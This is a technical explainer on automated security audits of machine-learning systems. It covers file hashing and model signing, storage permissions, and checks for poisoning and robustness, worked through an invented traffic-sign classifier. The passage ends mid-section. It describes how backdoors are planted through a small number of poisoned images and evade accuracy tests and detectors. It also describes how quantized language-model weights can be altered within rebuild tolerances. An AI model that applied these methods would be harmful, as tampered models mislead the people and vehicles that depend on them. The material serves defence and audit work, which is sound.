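# Automated security audits of machine-learning systems: model files, training data and robustness

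## What the audit examines and what it guards against

An automated security audit of a machine-learning system is a fixed series of checks that software runs before the system goes into use. Some check whether the files are the ones the developers meant to release, who can alter them, and whether they contain hidden code. Others examine the training data and how the finished model responds to hostile input. *Security & Privacy*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-learning systems, defines security as protecting data, models and infrastructure from unauthorised access, manipulation or disruption, and treats privacy as a separate concern with its own defences. The audit deals mainly with manipulation, and does not test whether an outsider could steal the model or recover personal data from it.

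### How developers build a machine-learning system

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples. To build a model that sorts photographs of road signs by type, for instance, developers collect photographs and label each one "stop", "speed limit" and so on. Training then adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers match most of the labels. The developers save the weights to a file and copy it to a server or a car, where the model labels new photographs, a stage called serving.

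Most teams download a model that somebody else has trained on a larger collection of images, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own images. This saves weeks of computing, but it also brings a file from an outside source into the system.

An artefact is any file the system depends on. Every stage has its own:

| Stage | Artefacts in a road-sign system | Who could tamper |
|---|---|---|
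| Data | Photographs, labels, the script that crops and resizes, the split into training and test images | Contributors, labellers, insiders |
| Training | Downloaded base model, training script, settings, software libraries | The publisher of the base model or a library, insiders |
| Saved model files | Weights, configuration, list of class names | Insiders, anyone who controls the storage |
| Serving | Server software, routing rules, logs | Insiders; users, but only through what they send |

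Small files matter as much as large ones. If someone swaps "stop sign" and "speed limit" in the list of class names, every stop sign is labeled as a speed limit, even though the weights are unchanged. A one-line edit to the routing rules can also send live traffic to a different model. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) adds records, including experiment databases and audit logs, to the list of things to protect.

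Much of the audit's design follows from a distinction that Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) draw in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* between model weights and files that people can read. A person can work out what a script or configuration file does by reading it, but can't do the same with weights, because training spreads the model's behaviour across all the numbers. Repeating the training and comparing the results doesn't work either, because two runs of the same procedure produce different weights. A digest is a short value computed from a file that in practice changes if any bit of the file changes. It can therefore identify a weights file, but it can't show how the file was made. Somebody has to record that history, called the file's provenance, as the file is being made.

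The audit does not examine the libraries that a machine-learning system depends on, because ordinary software-security tools already cover them. These libraries can be extensive. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a typical stack of 48 open-source projects and found that it pulled in 11,508 packages, roughly 392 million lines of code.

*Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of training, validation, deployment and monitoring, with retraining as road conditions change. Each retraining produces a new weights file, and an audit of the old file provides little evidence about the new one.

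### The traffic-sign example

The worked example throughout is an invented traffic-sign classifier. A team downloads a general image model and fine-tunes it on 40,000 photographs in ten classes. The largest class has 8,000 photographs and the smallest has 400, a twentyfold class imbalance. The test set has another 1,000 photographs in the same proportions, so it includes 200 from the largest class and only 10 from the smallest.

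These figures are close to real ones. In *Man vs. Computer* (2012), Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe a widely used collection of German road signs that they built from about ten hours of driving video. It has 51,840 images in 43 classes of unequal size, with 12,630 images for testing and about 39,000 for training. They kept all images of each physical sign in either the training set or the test set, so that a model couldn't score well by recognising signs it had already seen.

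The attacked version of the example differs only in 200 of the 40,000 training photographs, which show a small sticker on the sign and carry a false label. The attacker wants the model to connect the sticker with the false label, so that it misreads a real sign with the same sticker. Deliberately altering training data to change what a model learns is called poisoning. The hidden behaviour that poisoning leaves here is a backdoor, and the sticker is the backdoor's trigger.

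Two hundred images are 0.5% of the training set. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests many backdoor attacks against many defences, uses poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, so the example is toward the low end. The stickered images make up a larger share of all the images with the false label, from 2.5% if that label belongs to the largest class to half if it belongs to the smallest.

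### Who might attack, and what they would gain

A threat model describes who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. An audit needs one because no system is secure against an attacker who can do everything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the attacker's capabilities, which include control of the training data, the weights, the source code and the inputs at the time of use. For the traffic-sign system, four kinds of attacker together cover these capabilities.

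An outsider who publishes a model doesn't need access to a team's computers, because the team downloads the file itself. The outsider may want to take over the machine that uses the model. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) builds its threat model around an attacker who hides code in a model file for this purpose, whether the code runs on loading or later, during training or prediction. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

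The same outsider may instead want to control the model's predictions, and can publish a file that contains no code but has a backdoor in the weights. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor. In *BadNets*, an early paper on backdoors, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign model on clean Swedish signs. The new model's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The trigger lowered an honestly trained model's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

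An insider with write access can overwrite the weights, change labels, edit the training script or redirect traffic, and may do so for money or out of spite. Intruders who obtain an employee's password or break into the system that builds releases belong in the same category. Early in 2026, attackers got into the automated build of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a release like this can carry a valid signature, the cryptographic mark that ties files to their publisher, because the legitimate build system produced it.

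A data contributor supplies photographs, labels or both, but never touches the model. Communications of the ACM's *Strengthening Security Throughout the ML/AI Lifecycle* describes a criminal who adds entries for his own malware to a public dataset and marks them safe. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar, real attack on VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, in which attackers submitted many near-copies of one piece of ransomware until the service misclassified it. The attackers relied on the service continuing to learn from new submissions. In the traffic-sign example, the contributor has to control both labels and photographs. Attacks that use photographs alone also exist, but they typically need more photographs.

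A user can send inputs to the system but can't change anything inside it. For a sign classifier, the user is anyone who can reach a road sign. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that altered physical signs fooled recognisers 83.3% of the time on average, and up to 97% of the time on the commercial systems in two top-selling cars. Attackers often need much less skill. Researchers identified 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

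The sticker attack requires two of these roles. Someone must plant the training images, and someone must later put the sticker on a real sign. The second step is easy, so the audit has to concentrate on the first.

### Why an accuracy test is not enough, and where experts come in

Developers already test their models, usually by measuring accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly. This shows how well the model does on photographs like the ones it learned from. None of the 1,000 test photographs in the example has a sticker on it, so a model with the backdoor can still pass.

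Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor can leave a model's accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. Their US traffic-sign model without a backdoor averaged 90.0% on clean images. A version with a yellow square as its trigger averaged 89.3%, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. With a picture of a flower as the trigger, clean accuracy was 90.2%, slightly higher than without a backdoor. In the example's test of 1,000 images, a fall of 0.7 points would be seven images. The standard error of a 90% score on that test is about 0.95 points, so the fall would be indistinguishable from chance.

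Later experiments had similar results. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and of clothing worked at least 96.7% of the time, while clean accuracy never fell by more than 3.3 points. Some of those runs poisoned as much as 20% of the data, far more than 0.5%. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) is closer to the example. It used a yellow square on the German signs, with 30 altered images for each class under attack, and reported a high success rate with no clear loss of accuracy.

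An accuracy test does expose cruder sabotage. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning meant to degrade a model's overall performance usually shows up in the standard measures. The test is weaker at revealing failures on small classes, even when no one has attacked the model. A classifier that got all ten test images of the example's smallest class wrong would lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) reports a milder case on the German signs, where a model trained on clean data reached nearly 98% accuracy overall but did notably badly on two of the 43 classes.

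In a manual expert assessment, specialists try to break one system by whatever means occur to them. This is usually called red teaming when they play the attacker. They can invent an attack for that system, whereas an automated audit runs a fixed list of checks and finds only what its designers had in mind. The audit takes little effort to repeat, however, and two people who run it on the same files should get the same result. A team can therefore run it on every release and add a gate, a rule that blocks the release unless a check gives an acceptable result. O'Reilly's *Security for Machine Learning* treats audits, red teaming and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) as separate processes, all additional to textbook model assessment, which it says will not detect the main known threats.

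### The six checks

The checks run from the file inwards, partly because nobody should open a model file before scanning it.

| Order | Check | Question | Accidents it can reveal | Attacks it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File identity | Are these exactly the files the publisher released? | Damaged download, wrong version | Swapped or altered file |
| 2 | Write access | Who can change the files, data and code? | Folder left open to everyone | Route for an insider or intruder |
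| 3 | Hidden code | Would opening a file run code that nobody asked for? | Unsafe file format chosen out of habit | Malware inside a model file |
| 4 | Data quality | Are the labels right, the images sound and the classes large enough? | Labelling slips, broken images, class imbalance | Careless label tampering |
| 5 | Poisoning and backdoors | Did anyone plant examples or weights that produce hidden behaviour? | Chance shortcuts, such as a watermark found in only one class | The 200 stickered images |
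| 6 | Robustness | How often is the model still right when the input changes? | Failure in rain, blur or poor light | Adversarial examples |

The last check against deliberate attack measures robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried. The attack may change each input only within a stated limit.

The division into six is coarse. Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists 22 types of threat in the supply chain alone. Five of them are ways of manipulating the model, including poisoning data and tampering with labels.

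### Accidents and adversaries

The same tool often looks for both accidents and attacks, and is much better at finding accidents. Comparing a file's digest with the published one will in practice reveal any damaged download, but it reveals a swapped file only if the attacker couldn't also replace the published digest. A program that looks for unusual images will find a photograph of a hedge labelled "stop", because nobody tried to make the hedge look like a sign. A poisoner who knows about the program can choose images that pass it. Adapting to a defence in this way works well. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one group of researchers got round 13 published defences against adversarial examples by designing attacks for each one.

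Even an attacker who does not adapt to a defence can sometimes evade it by poisoning less of the data. One defence in *BackdoorBench* flags suspect training images by how the model's error on them behaves early in training. In one test, all 500 images it flagged were poisoned when 10% of the data was poisoned, but none of the 500 were when the rate was 5%. A team that tested the defence only at the higher rate would have missed this failure.

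An auditor can therefore infer little about how well a check detects attacks from its detection rate on honest mistakes, or about light attacks from its rate on heavy ones. The false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that a check flags, also needs careful interpretation. Suppose a check finds all of the 200 stickered photographs and wrongly flags just 1% of the 39,800 harmless ones, which is 398. About two thirds of the 598 flagged photographs are then harmless.

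## Checking that the model files are the intended ones: hashes and signatures

The first of the six checks compares the files a team is about to use with the files the publisher released. It uses digests and signatures, which are almost always reliable for their narrow purposes. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to compare the files with.

### What SHA-256 computes

SHA-256, the usual choice of hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, which tools print as 64 hexadecimal digits. It pads the file to a multiple of 64 bytes and cuts it into 64-byte blocks. It mixes the first block into a fixed 256-bit value to get a new value, mixes the second block into that, and so on to the end of the file. The last value is the digest. A change to one block therefore also changes the values that follow, including the digest.

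A hash function is useful for security only if it is hard to find a file that produces a given digest. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists this as one of two properties that designers aim for. The other is that it should be hard to find any two files with the same digest. An attacker who wants to swap a model file needs a different file with the same digest as the original. Without a shortcut, the attacker has to make variants and hash each one, and each has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching a 256-bit digest, or about 1 in 10^77. A machine that tried 10^21 variants a second would need more than 10^48 years on average.

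A dishonest publisher has an easier task because it can prepare both files itself, a clean one for reviewers and a malicious one for customers. Finding two files with the same digest needs about 2^128 attempts, which would still take the same machine around 11 billion years. Researchers have found such pairs for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so an audit should not accept digests from either. Confidence in SHA-256 comes from years of failed attempts to break it, since no mathematical proof guarantees that it will hold up.

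### Hashing a model made of many files

A released model is usually a folder of files, and the standard way to hash it is to make a manifest, a list of every file in the release with its digest. Hashing the manifest then gives one short value that covers the name and contents of every listed file. Joining the files together and hashing the result would be ambiguous, because a file containing "ab" followed by one containing "c" gives the same bytes as "a" followed by "bc".

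Suppose the traffic-sign release has five files: the weights, the configuration, the list of class names, the script that resizes photographs, and a tiny file called `active_model`. This last file contains the single character 1, which tells the server to use the audited model. A 2 would select an older model that is still on the server. On Linux, one command records the digests and another compares them later:

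```
sha256sum weights.bin config.json classes.txt resize.py active_model > manifest.txt
sha256sum --check manifest.txt
```

Now someone changes the 1 to a 2. The folder is the same size as before, and the two characters differ by only two bits, but the digests have nothing visibly in common:

| Content of `active_model` | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b |
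| 2 | d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35 |

The second command reports that `active_model` failed and the other four files passed. It would also report a failure if one byte of the weights had changed, but nobody could tell from the digest what the change does.

The comparison checks only the files on the list, so it still passes if someone adds a sixth file, such as a script that the server will load automatically. The audit must therefore compare the list of file names as well. The comparison will also raise some false alarms, because the digest changes if a text editor adds a line break at the end of `classes.txt` or a tool converts Windows line endings. Teams should hash the files in exactly the form the server will read.

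### Where the trusted digest comes from

An attacker who can overwrite the weights can often overwrite `manifest.txt` too. Rerunning the first command on the altered files produces a new manifest, and the check then passes.

Keeping the digest somewhere safer solves part of the problem. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) writes that people who run software registries keep asking him what a signature would add, since their tools already store the hash of every package. He answers that a stored hash shows the bytes haven't changed since somebody stored it, but "it can't tell you whether they were ever the right bytes". If the team's base model already had a backdoor when it was downloaded, the file will still match its own digest.

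Storing a digest is still worthwhile. The team should record the base model's digest on the day it chooses the model, keep the record where people who can alter the model cannot change it, and check the model against it before every use. This practice, called pinning, detects when a publisher or intruder has put a different file at the same address, which can easily happen when the address points to the current version rather than a fixed revision.

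The traffic-sign team needs at least two pins, one for the base model as it arrived and one for the release that the team built from it. Fine-tuning produces new weights, so the publisher's digest can't be used to check the file that goes into the car.

### How model signing works

Pinning leaves the first download unprotected, but the team can check that file with a digital signature. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who controls the download site can replace the weights and the manifest, but can't sign the new manifest without the private key.

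The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025), Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain that one signature covers a manifest of all the files in a release, which can include weights, configuration and datasets. The signature sits in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. Publishers can sign with keys they already have, certificates from their company, or Sigstore, a free service that doesn't require them to maintain a long-lived key.

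With Sigstore, signing goes as follows:

1. The signing tool hashes every file and writes the manifest.
2. The publisher, or the automated system that trained the model, logs in to an identity provider such as GitHub. The provider returns a token, a short piece of data that confirms the identity.
3. The tool makes a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate that links the key to the identity and expires after about ten minutes.
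4. The tool signs the manifest and throws away the private key.
5. A public log, which anyone can read and nobody is supposed to be able to edit, stores the signature and the certificate. The publisher uploads proof of the log entry along with the model.

A user's tool then hashes the files again and compares the digests with those in the manifest. It checks the signature against the public key in the certificate and confirms that the certificate names the expected signer. By then the certificate has almost always expired, so the tool also looks for evidence, which the log entry can provide, that the signing took place within the certificate's ten-minute validity period.

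Checking who signed a model matters as much as checking that the signature is valid. Anyone with an account at a supported provider can get a certificate, so an attacker can put a valid signature on a malicious model. The verification command therefore requires the user to specify the expected identity and the provider that confirmed it. The user still has to get that identity from a trustworthy source, but this is easier than getting a digest from one, because a publisher's identity can stay the same for years while its digests change with every release.

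The log is meant to expose attacks that the signature can't stop. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who signs an unauthorised model in the company's name. The signature will pass verification, but it also leaves a public entry in the log, which helps only if somebody at the company is reading it.

### Old versions, missing signatures and who signs today

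The signature on an old version of a model stays valid after the publisher releases a new one. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can put back an older signed version with a known fault, or substitute a different model from the same publisher, and every signature check will still pass. He proposes that the user's policy name the expected model and, where possible, its version, as well as the signer. Pinning the model's digest also stops both substitutions, but the user must then update the digest for every release.

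Software registries have a more elaborate defence called The Update Framework. As Nesbitt describes it, the registry splits signing among several keys. Keys kept offline approve new files, and a single online key signs short-lived statements that the list of files is up to date. An intruder who steals the online key can't add or change a file. Version numbers can only go up, so a client rejects an old list, and it also detects when the statements stop arriving. Kliukovkin lists protection against old versions of models as an open question.

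An attacker can also delete the signature. If the checking program skips the check when there is no signature, it will let the altered model through, so it has to treat a missing signature, an unreachable service or its own crash as a failure. Kliukovkin's design does this, and he accepts that anyone who can damage the storage can therefore stop the model from starting. His design also has a warning-only mode, which he recommends only as a temporary step for systems already in use.

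Publishers have adopted model signing more widely than users have adopted signature checking. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue in the OpenSSF format. Red Hat ships a tool that checks signatures before a model starts, but an operator has to mark which models it should check, and according to Kliukovkin, checks at download still have to be enforced manually. Sigstore has recommended that every training pipeline sign its models by default and has proposed building signing into model-sharing sites and training libraries. A team can't make up for a missing signature on its base model, but it can pin the digest and note in the audit that the first download couldn't be checked against a signature.

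### What the check costs

Hashing speed hardly matters for a small model. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a 100-megabyte image classifier would take about half a second. The time becomes noticeable for the largest models, especially when a service starts new copies many times a day.

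Kliukovkin measured two ways of hashing model files for KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of servers. One hashes the data as it arrives, and the other hashes it in a separate pass after the download. He used files of 14 and 140 gigabytes, the sizes of typical language models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download with no check | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
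| Hashing during download | 190.4 s (under 0.1% more) | 2,219.8 s (no measurable difference) |
| Hashing after download | 203.6 s (7.0% more) | 3,406.8 s (53.4% more) |

Hashing a file during the download adds almost no time because the processor works faster than the disk and network can supply data. Hashing it in a separate pass means reading the file again. The test machine had 32 gigabytes of memory, so it could keep the smaller file there and reread it quickly, but it had to reread the larger one from disk, which added nearly 20 minutes. Reading 140 gigabytes at the disk's rated speed takes about 18 minutes, so a faster disk would shorten the second pass.

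A hash computed during the download can't be checked until the last byte arrives, so no program should open the file before then. The figures also leave out the signature check itself, which Kliukovkin did not measure. The time that check takes doesn't depend on the size of the model.

The check has to run in the program that receives the model data. In KServe's ordinary setup, a security rule can inspect a model's address before the service starts, but the download happens afterwards, and the contents at that address can change in between. Even a check in the receiving program can't detect changes made after it finishes. Whether such changes are possible depends on who can write to the files.

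### Why a signed original does not vouch for a compressed copy

Many people who run a language model on their own computer use a quantized copy rather than the weights the developer signed. The copy stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen, so it takes up far less memory, and it usually performs nearly as well. But its bytes are different, so its digest has no visible relation to the original's, and someone other than the developer has usually made it.

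The person who made a compressed copy of a model could sign it, but the signature would only show who made the copy. Someone who added a backdoor during compression could sign the result just as easily. To connect a copy to the signed original, a third party has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same bytes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether anybody could do that. The study took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a popular format for compressed models, from Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that contained no model weights, leaving 198.

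None of the 198 repositories recorded enough information to meet Liu and Tsai's standard for a rebuild, although 148 passed the test for obtainable source weights and calibration data. The missing information was how the publisher had built the compression program, including the compiler and the type of processor. The GGUF format has no field for this, so a score of zero was partly inevitable. Liu and Tsai also searched the written descriptions that accompany the models, and found that 19 gave the program's version but none gave the full build details.

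They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher who disclosed more than most. With only the published information they succeeded with one. Two further details brought the total to seven on a machine with an ordinary PC processor:

- **The recipe.** A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests that the whole model uses one 4-bit format. The publisher had in fact kept some parts at higher precision, and the standard settings for that label didn't reproduce the choice. Liu and Tsai read the actual formats from the finished file.
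- **A compiler setting.** Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single operation that rounds once, where others round twice. The tiny difference sometimes tips the program towards another scale for a block of weights, and this changes the stored numbers.

They rebuilt five of the eight on an Arm processor, the type in recent Apple computers. Two of the three failures were trivial, since the files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros. The third file failed on both machines. It came from an older version of the program, which adapts to the exact processor it is built on.

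The publisher also has to supply the calibration data, which are statistics the program uses to judge which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute these statistics from the same text, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The differences were typically only about 5 parts in 100,000, but using the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the 335 blocks of numbers in the finished model.

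These harmless differences can hide an attack. If two honest rebuilds can differ, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering, and a checker has to decide how much difference to tolerate. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could make up to about two million small changes, just under 0.2% of the 4-bit weights, without exceeding the tolerance. Far fewer changes can alter the model's answers. By slightly altering only the numbers that represent a single word, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The same method worked on a factual question but failed on a simple sum.

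Rebuilding a random sample of the file to save time doesn't solve this. If an attacker has altered m of the N blocks in a file and the checker rebuilds k of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is never more than km/N. With 10 altered blocks in a million, a checker who rebuilds 10,000 has at most a 10% chance of catching the attack. Sampling is weakest against the careful attacker who changes very little.

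A better solution is to remove the differences at the source. One compiler option made the program produce identical files on both machines for all four formats tested. The model's average error on ordinary text rose by 0.06%, which was within the margin of error. As of September 2026, the option was still not the default. Even an exact rebuild can't detect an original that an attacker has prepared to behave well at full precision and badly once compressed, because compressing it without tampering will produce the same file every time.

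If the traffic-sign team compresses its own model to fit a car's computer, it is much better placed to verify the file than someone who downloads a stranger's copy, because it can hash the file before and after compression and save the program version, build settings, recipe and calibration data with the release. The car must check its file against the digest of the compressed version.

The same reasoning applies to everything around the weights: a signature that covers only the weights leaves templates and configuration files unprotected.

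### When the checking software is at fault

A signature check can also pass because of a bug in the software that performs it. On 3 December 2026, *No, not RSA-2048*, from the software-security company Chainguard, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker with one stolen login token forge Sigstore signatures indefinitely. Chainguard had found the flaw with its own AI-based scanner and reported it on 22 November. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day.

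The flaw involved Ed25519, a common signature method in which a public key is a point on a mathematical curve. A signature consists of a point R and a number S. To check it against a public key A, the software tests whether

S·B = R + h·A,

where B is a fixed point and h is a hash of R, A and the message. The message affects the test only through h. Every such curve has an identity point, which behaves like zero in addition. If A is that point, h·A is zero for every message, and the test becomes S·B = R. Setting S to zero and R to the identity point satisfies it. One fixed signature is then valid for every message in the world.

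Sigstore accepted the identity point as a public key. An attacker with a stolen token could get a certificate that tied this useless key to the victim's name. The certificate still expired after ten minutes, but a timestamp from a separate service can serve as evidence that signing took place in time, and that timestamp covers the signature. Since the signature was always the same, one timestamp from those ten minutes worked for every file the attacker signed later. Chainguard notes that neither part of the design was broken on its own. This helps explain why tools that examine one program at a time miss such flaws.

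A simpler bug had come to light in July. OSV's *CVE-2026-48815* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that Sigstore's JavaScript library let users list conditions that a certificate had to meet but then ignored the list. Versions before 4.1.1 are affected.

Teams can catch bugs of this second type by giving the checking software files it should reject: the release with one byte changed, the release with no signature, a validly signed file from the wrong person, and, for each required condition, a certificate that breaks it. Such a test would not have revealed the Ed25519 flaw, because nobody would have thought to include that key. The practical defence against such flaws is to keep the software up to date and record which version performed each check, so that the team knows which checks to repeat.

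### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

The mathematics behind the signatures may be less secure than people believed. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The statement named no algorithms, but said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency and two other federal bodies had also said in a joint statement that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use but do not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

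Outside experts have tried to work out which algorithms are involved from guidance that the NSA published on the same day as that statement. In it, the agency tells operators of sensitive government networks to look for certain methods in their systems, including Ed25519 and several elliptic curves with shorter keys. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. He observes that the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the longer keys, so the list would probably look the same even without a new attack. In the news report *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) note that the guidance doesn't describe any of the listed methods as broken.

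Hurst's argument is a good reason not to read the list as an admission, but the question matters for model signing whoever is right. Sigstore can sign with ECDSA, which uses elliptic curves, and the list names the family that Ed25519 belongs to. If someone learned to recover private keys for one of these methods, they could sign a malicious model in the real publisher's name, and it would pass every verification step.

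An audit can prepare the team to act when an algorithm is publicly shown to be weak, even though the audit can't determine which algorithms are weak. The NSA's advice, which Garrett (2026) quotes in *What do we do with keys?*, begins by telling operators to record which algorithms each system uses for signatures and certificates. A model audit should do the same for every signature it relies on. A useful entry records more than "signature valid". It gives the algorithm and its key length or curve, the signer's identity, the certificate authority and its algorithm, the source of the timestamp, and the version of the checking software. If a method fails, the team can then search its records for the affected models within minutes.

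Signatures that have to last will eventually need to use the post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order sets a 2031 deadline for digital signatures on high-value and high-impact systems, and that the NSA's guidance suggests larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. In the meantime, a team that pinned a SHA-256 digest when it approved a model has some protection even if an attacker can forge signatures, because a new file with a forged signature still wouldn't match the old digest.

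## Checking who can change the files: permissions and storage access

The second check lists the people and programs that could change the files after they pass the first check. A short script can do this on a single computer. Cloud storage takes more work because write access can also come through a build job, a forgotten token or a repository name that nobody owns any more.

### Permission bits

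Linux and other Unix systems give every file an owner and a group, and store separate permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. MacKenzie and Meyering's *chmod(1)* (2025), the manual page for the command that sets permissions, uses one digit for each of these three classes. Each digit is the sum of the permissions granted, with read counting as 4, write as 2 and execute as 1. An extra digit at the front holds special settings and is usually 0.

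Suppose an account named `release` owns the traffic-sign weights, and the file's group is `vision`.

| Mode | Owner | Group | Everyone else | Who can change the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0644 | 6 (read, write) | 4 (read) | 4 (read) | `release` |
| 0664 | 6 (read, write) | 6 (read, write) | 4 (read) | `release` and everyone in `vision` |
| 0666 | 6 (read, write) | 6 (read, write) | 6 (read, write) | Every account on the computer |

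Any program running as root, the administrator account, can ignore these digits, and the file's owner can change them at any time. Mode 0444, which gives nobody write permission, therefore protects the file from the owner's mistakes but not from someone who has taken over the owner's account.

### How someone can replace a read-only file

A file's permission bits control access to its contents. Its name is an entry in a directory, and the directory's permission bits control who can add, remove or rename entries. According to *unlink(2)*, the Linux manual page on deletion, deleting a file requires write access to the directory that contains it. The manual page *RENAME(2)* from Tribblix, another Unix system, lists the same requirement for renaming. Neither operation requires write access to the file itself.

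If `weights.bin` has mode 0444 but its directory has mode 0777, any user can delete the file and save a different one under the same name. The new file can also have mode 0444, so a check of the file's mode alone would not detect the replacement.

If the weights are in `/srv/models/signs` and anyone can write to `/srv`, an attacker can rename `models` and put a new directory in its place. The script therefore has to check every directory on the path to the weights.

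Every user can create files in shared directories such as `/tmp`. The sticky bit, which makes the leading digit 1, prevents ordinary users from removing or renaming a file there unless they own the file or the directory. Someone could still create a `weights.bin` in `/tmp` before the release program does.

### What the script should test

For each file in the release, the script should test:

- **Owner.** The file should belong to the release account or root.
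- **Group.** If the group can write, the script should list its members, including accounts that have it as their primary group, which the usual member list omits.
- **World-write bit.** The last digit should not be 2, 3, 6 or 7.
- **Parent directories.** The same three tests apply to each one, up to the root of the file system.
- **Symbolic links.** A symbolic link is an entry that points to another path, so the script has to test the target and the target's parent directories as well.
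- **Access-control lists.** These grant rights to named users or groups beyond the three standard classes.

The GNU manual text that openSUSE distributes mentions that files can have other attributes besides permission bits, including access-control lists. On Linux, if a file has such a list, the group digit of its mode shows the most access that any named user or group can have. A file with mode 0664 may therefore be writable by one named person but not by the rest of the group.

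Programs that must open files in risky places need a stricter rule. *Where Do You Want to Go Today?*, a paper on attacks through file names, treats a directory as unsafe for a user if anyone except that user or root can write in it. Its method follows the path one step at a time and, after the first unsafe directory, refuses symbolic links, ".." (which moves up one level) and files with more than one name. Otherwise an attacker could plant a link in the unsafe directory and trick the program into opening a file from a protected one. Kupsch and Miller (2008), in *How to Open a File and Not Get Hacked*, showed that earlier methods of checking paths were insufficient and published replacement routines. A model audit can simply fail any release that has an unsafe directory on its path.

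Four Linux commands cover most of the list:

```
namei -l /srv/models/signs/weights.bin
find /srv/models/signs ! -type l \( -perm /022 -o ! -user release \)
find /srv/models/signs -type l
getfacl -R -s -p /srv/models/signs
```

The first prints the owner, group and mode of every step on the path. A clean result looks like this:

```
f: /srv/models/signs/weights.bin
drwxr-xr-x root    root    /
drwxr-xr-x root    root    srv
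drwxr-xr-x root    root    models
drwxr-xr-x release release signs
-rw-r--r-- release release weights.bin
```

`rw-r--r--` is another way to write 0644, and `rwxr-xr-x` is 0755. The other three commands look for files with loose permissions or the wrong owner, symbolic links, and access-control lists, and they print nothing on a clean release.

A simple script will flag some harmless settings. Symbolic links on Linux usually appear with mode 0777, but most systems ignore a link's own permissions, which is why the second command skips them. Many Linux distributions give each user a private group with no other members, and new files then often have mode 0664. A file with mode 0666 on a read-only disk looks writable by everyone, although nobody can write to it. The script should report these cases with an explanation, because a team that sees the same false alarm every week will stop reading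 the output.

### Cloud storage, registries and training jobs

Permission bits protect only the copy on that computer. When the team uploads its weights to a bucket, a named storage area in the cloud, the provider applies its own access rules. A model registry, which tracks a team's model versions and records which one to use, also has its own access rules.

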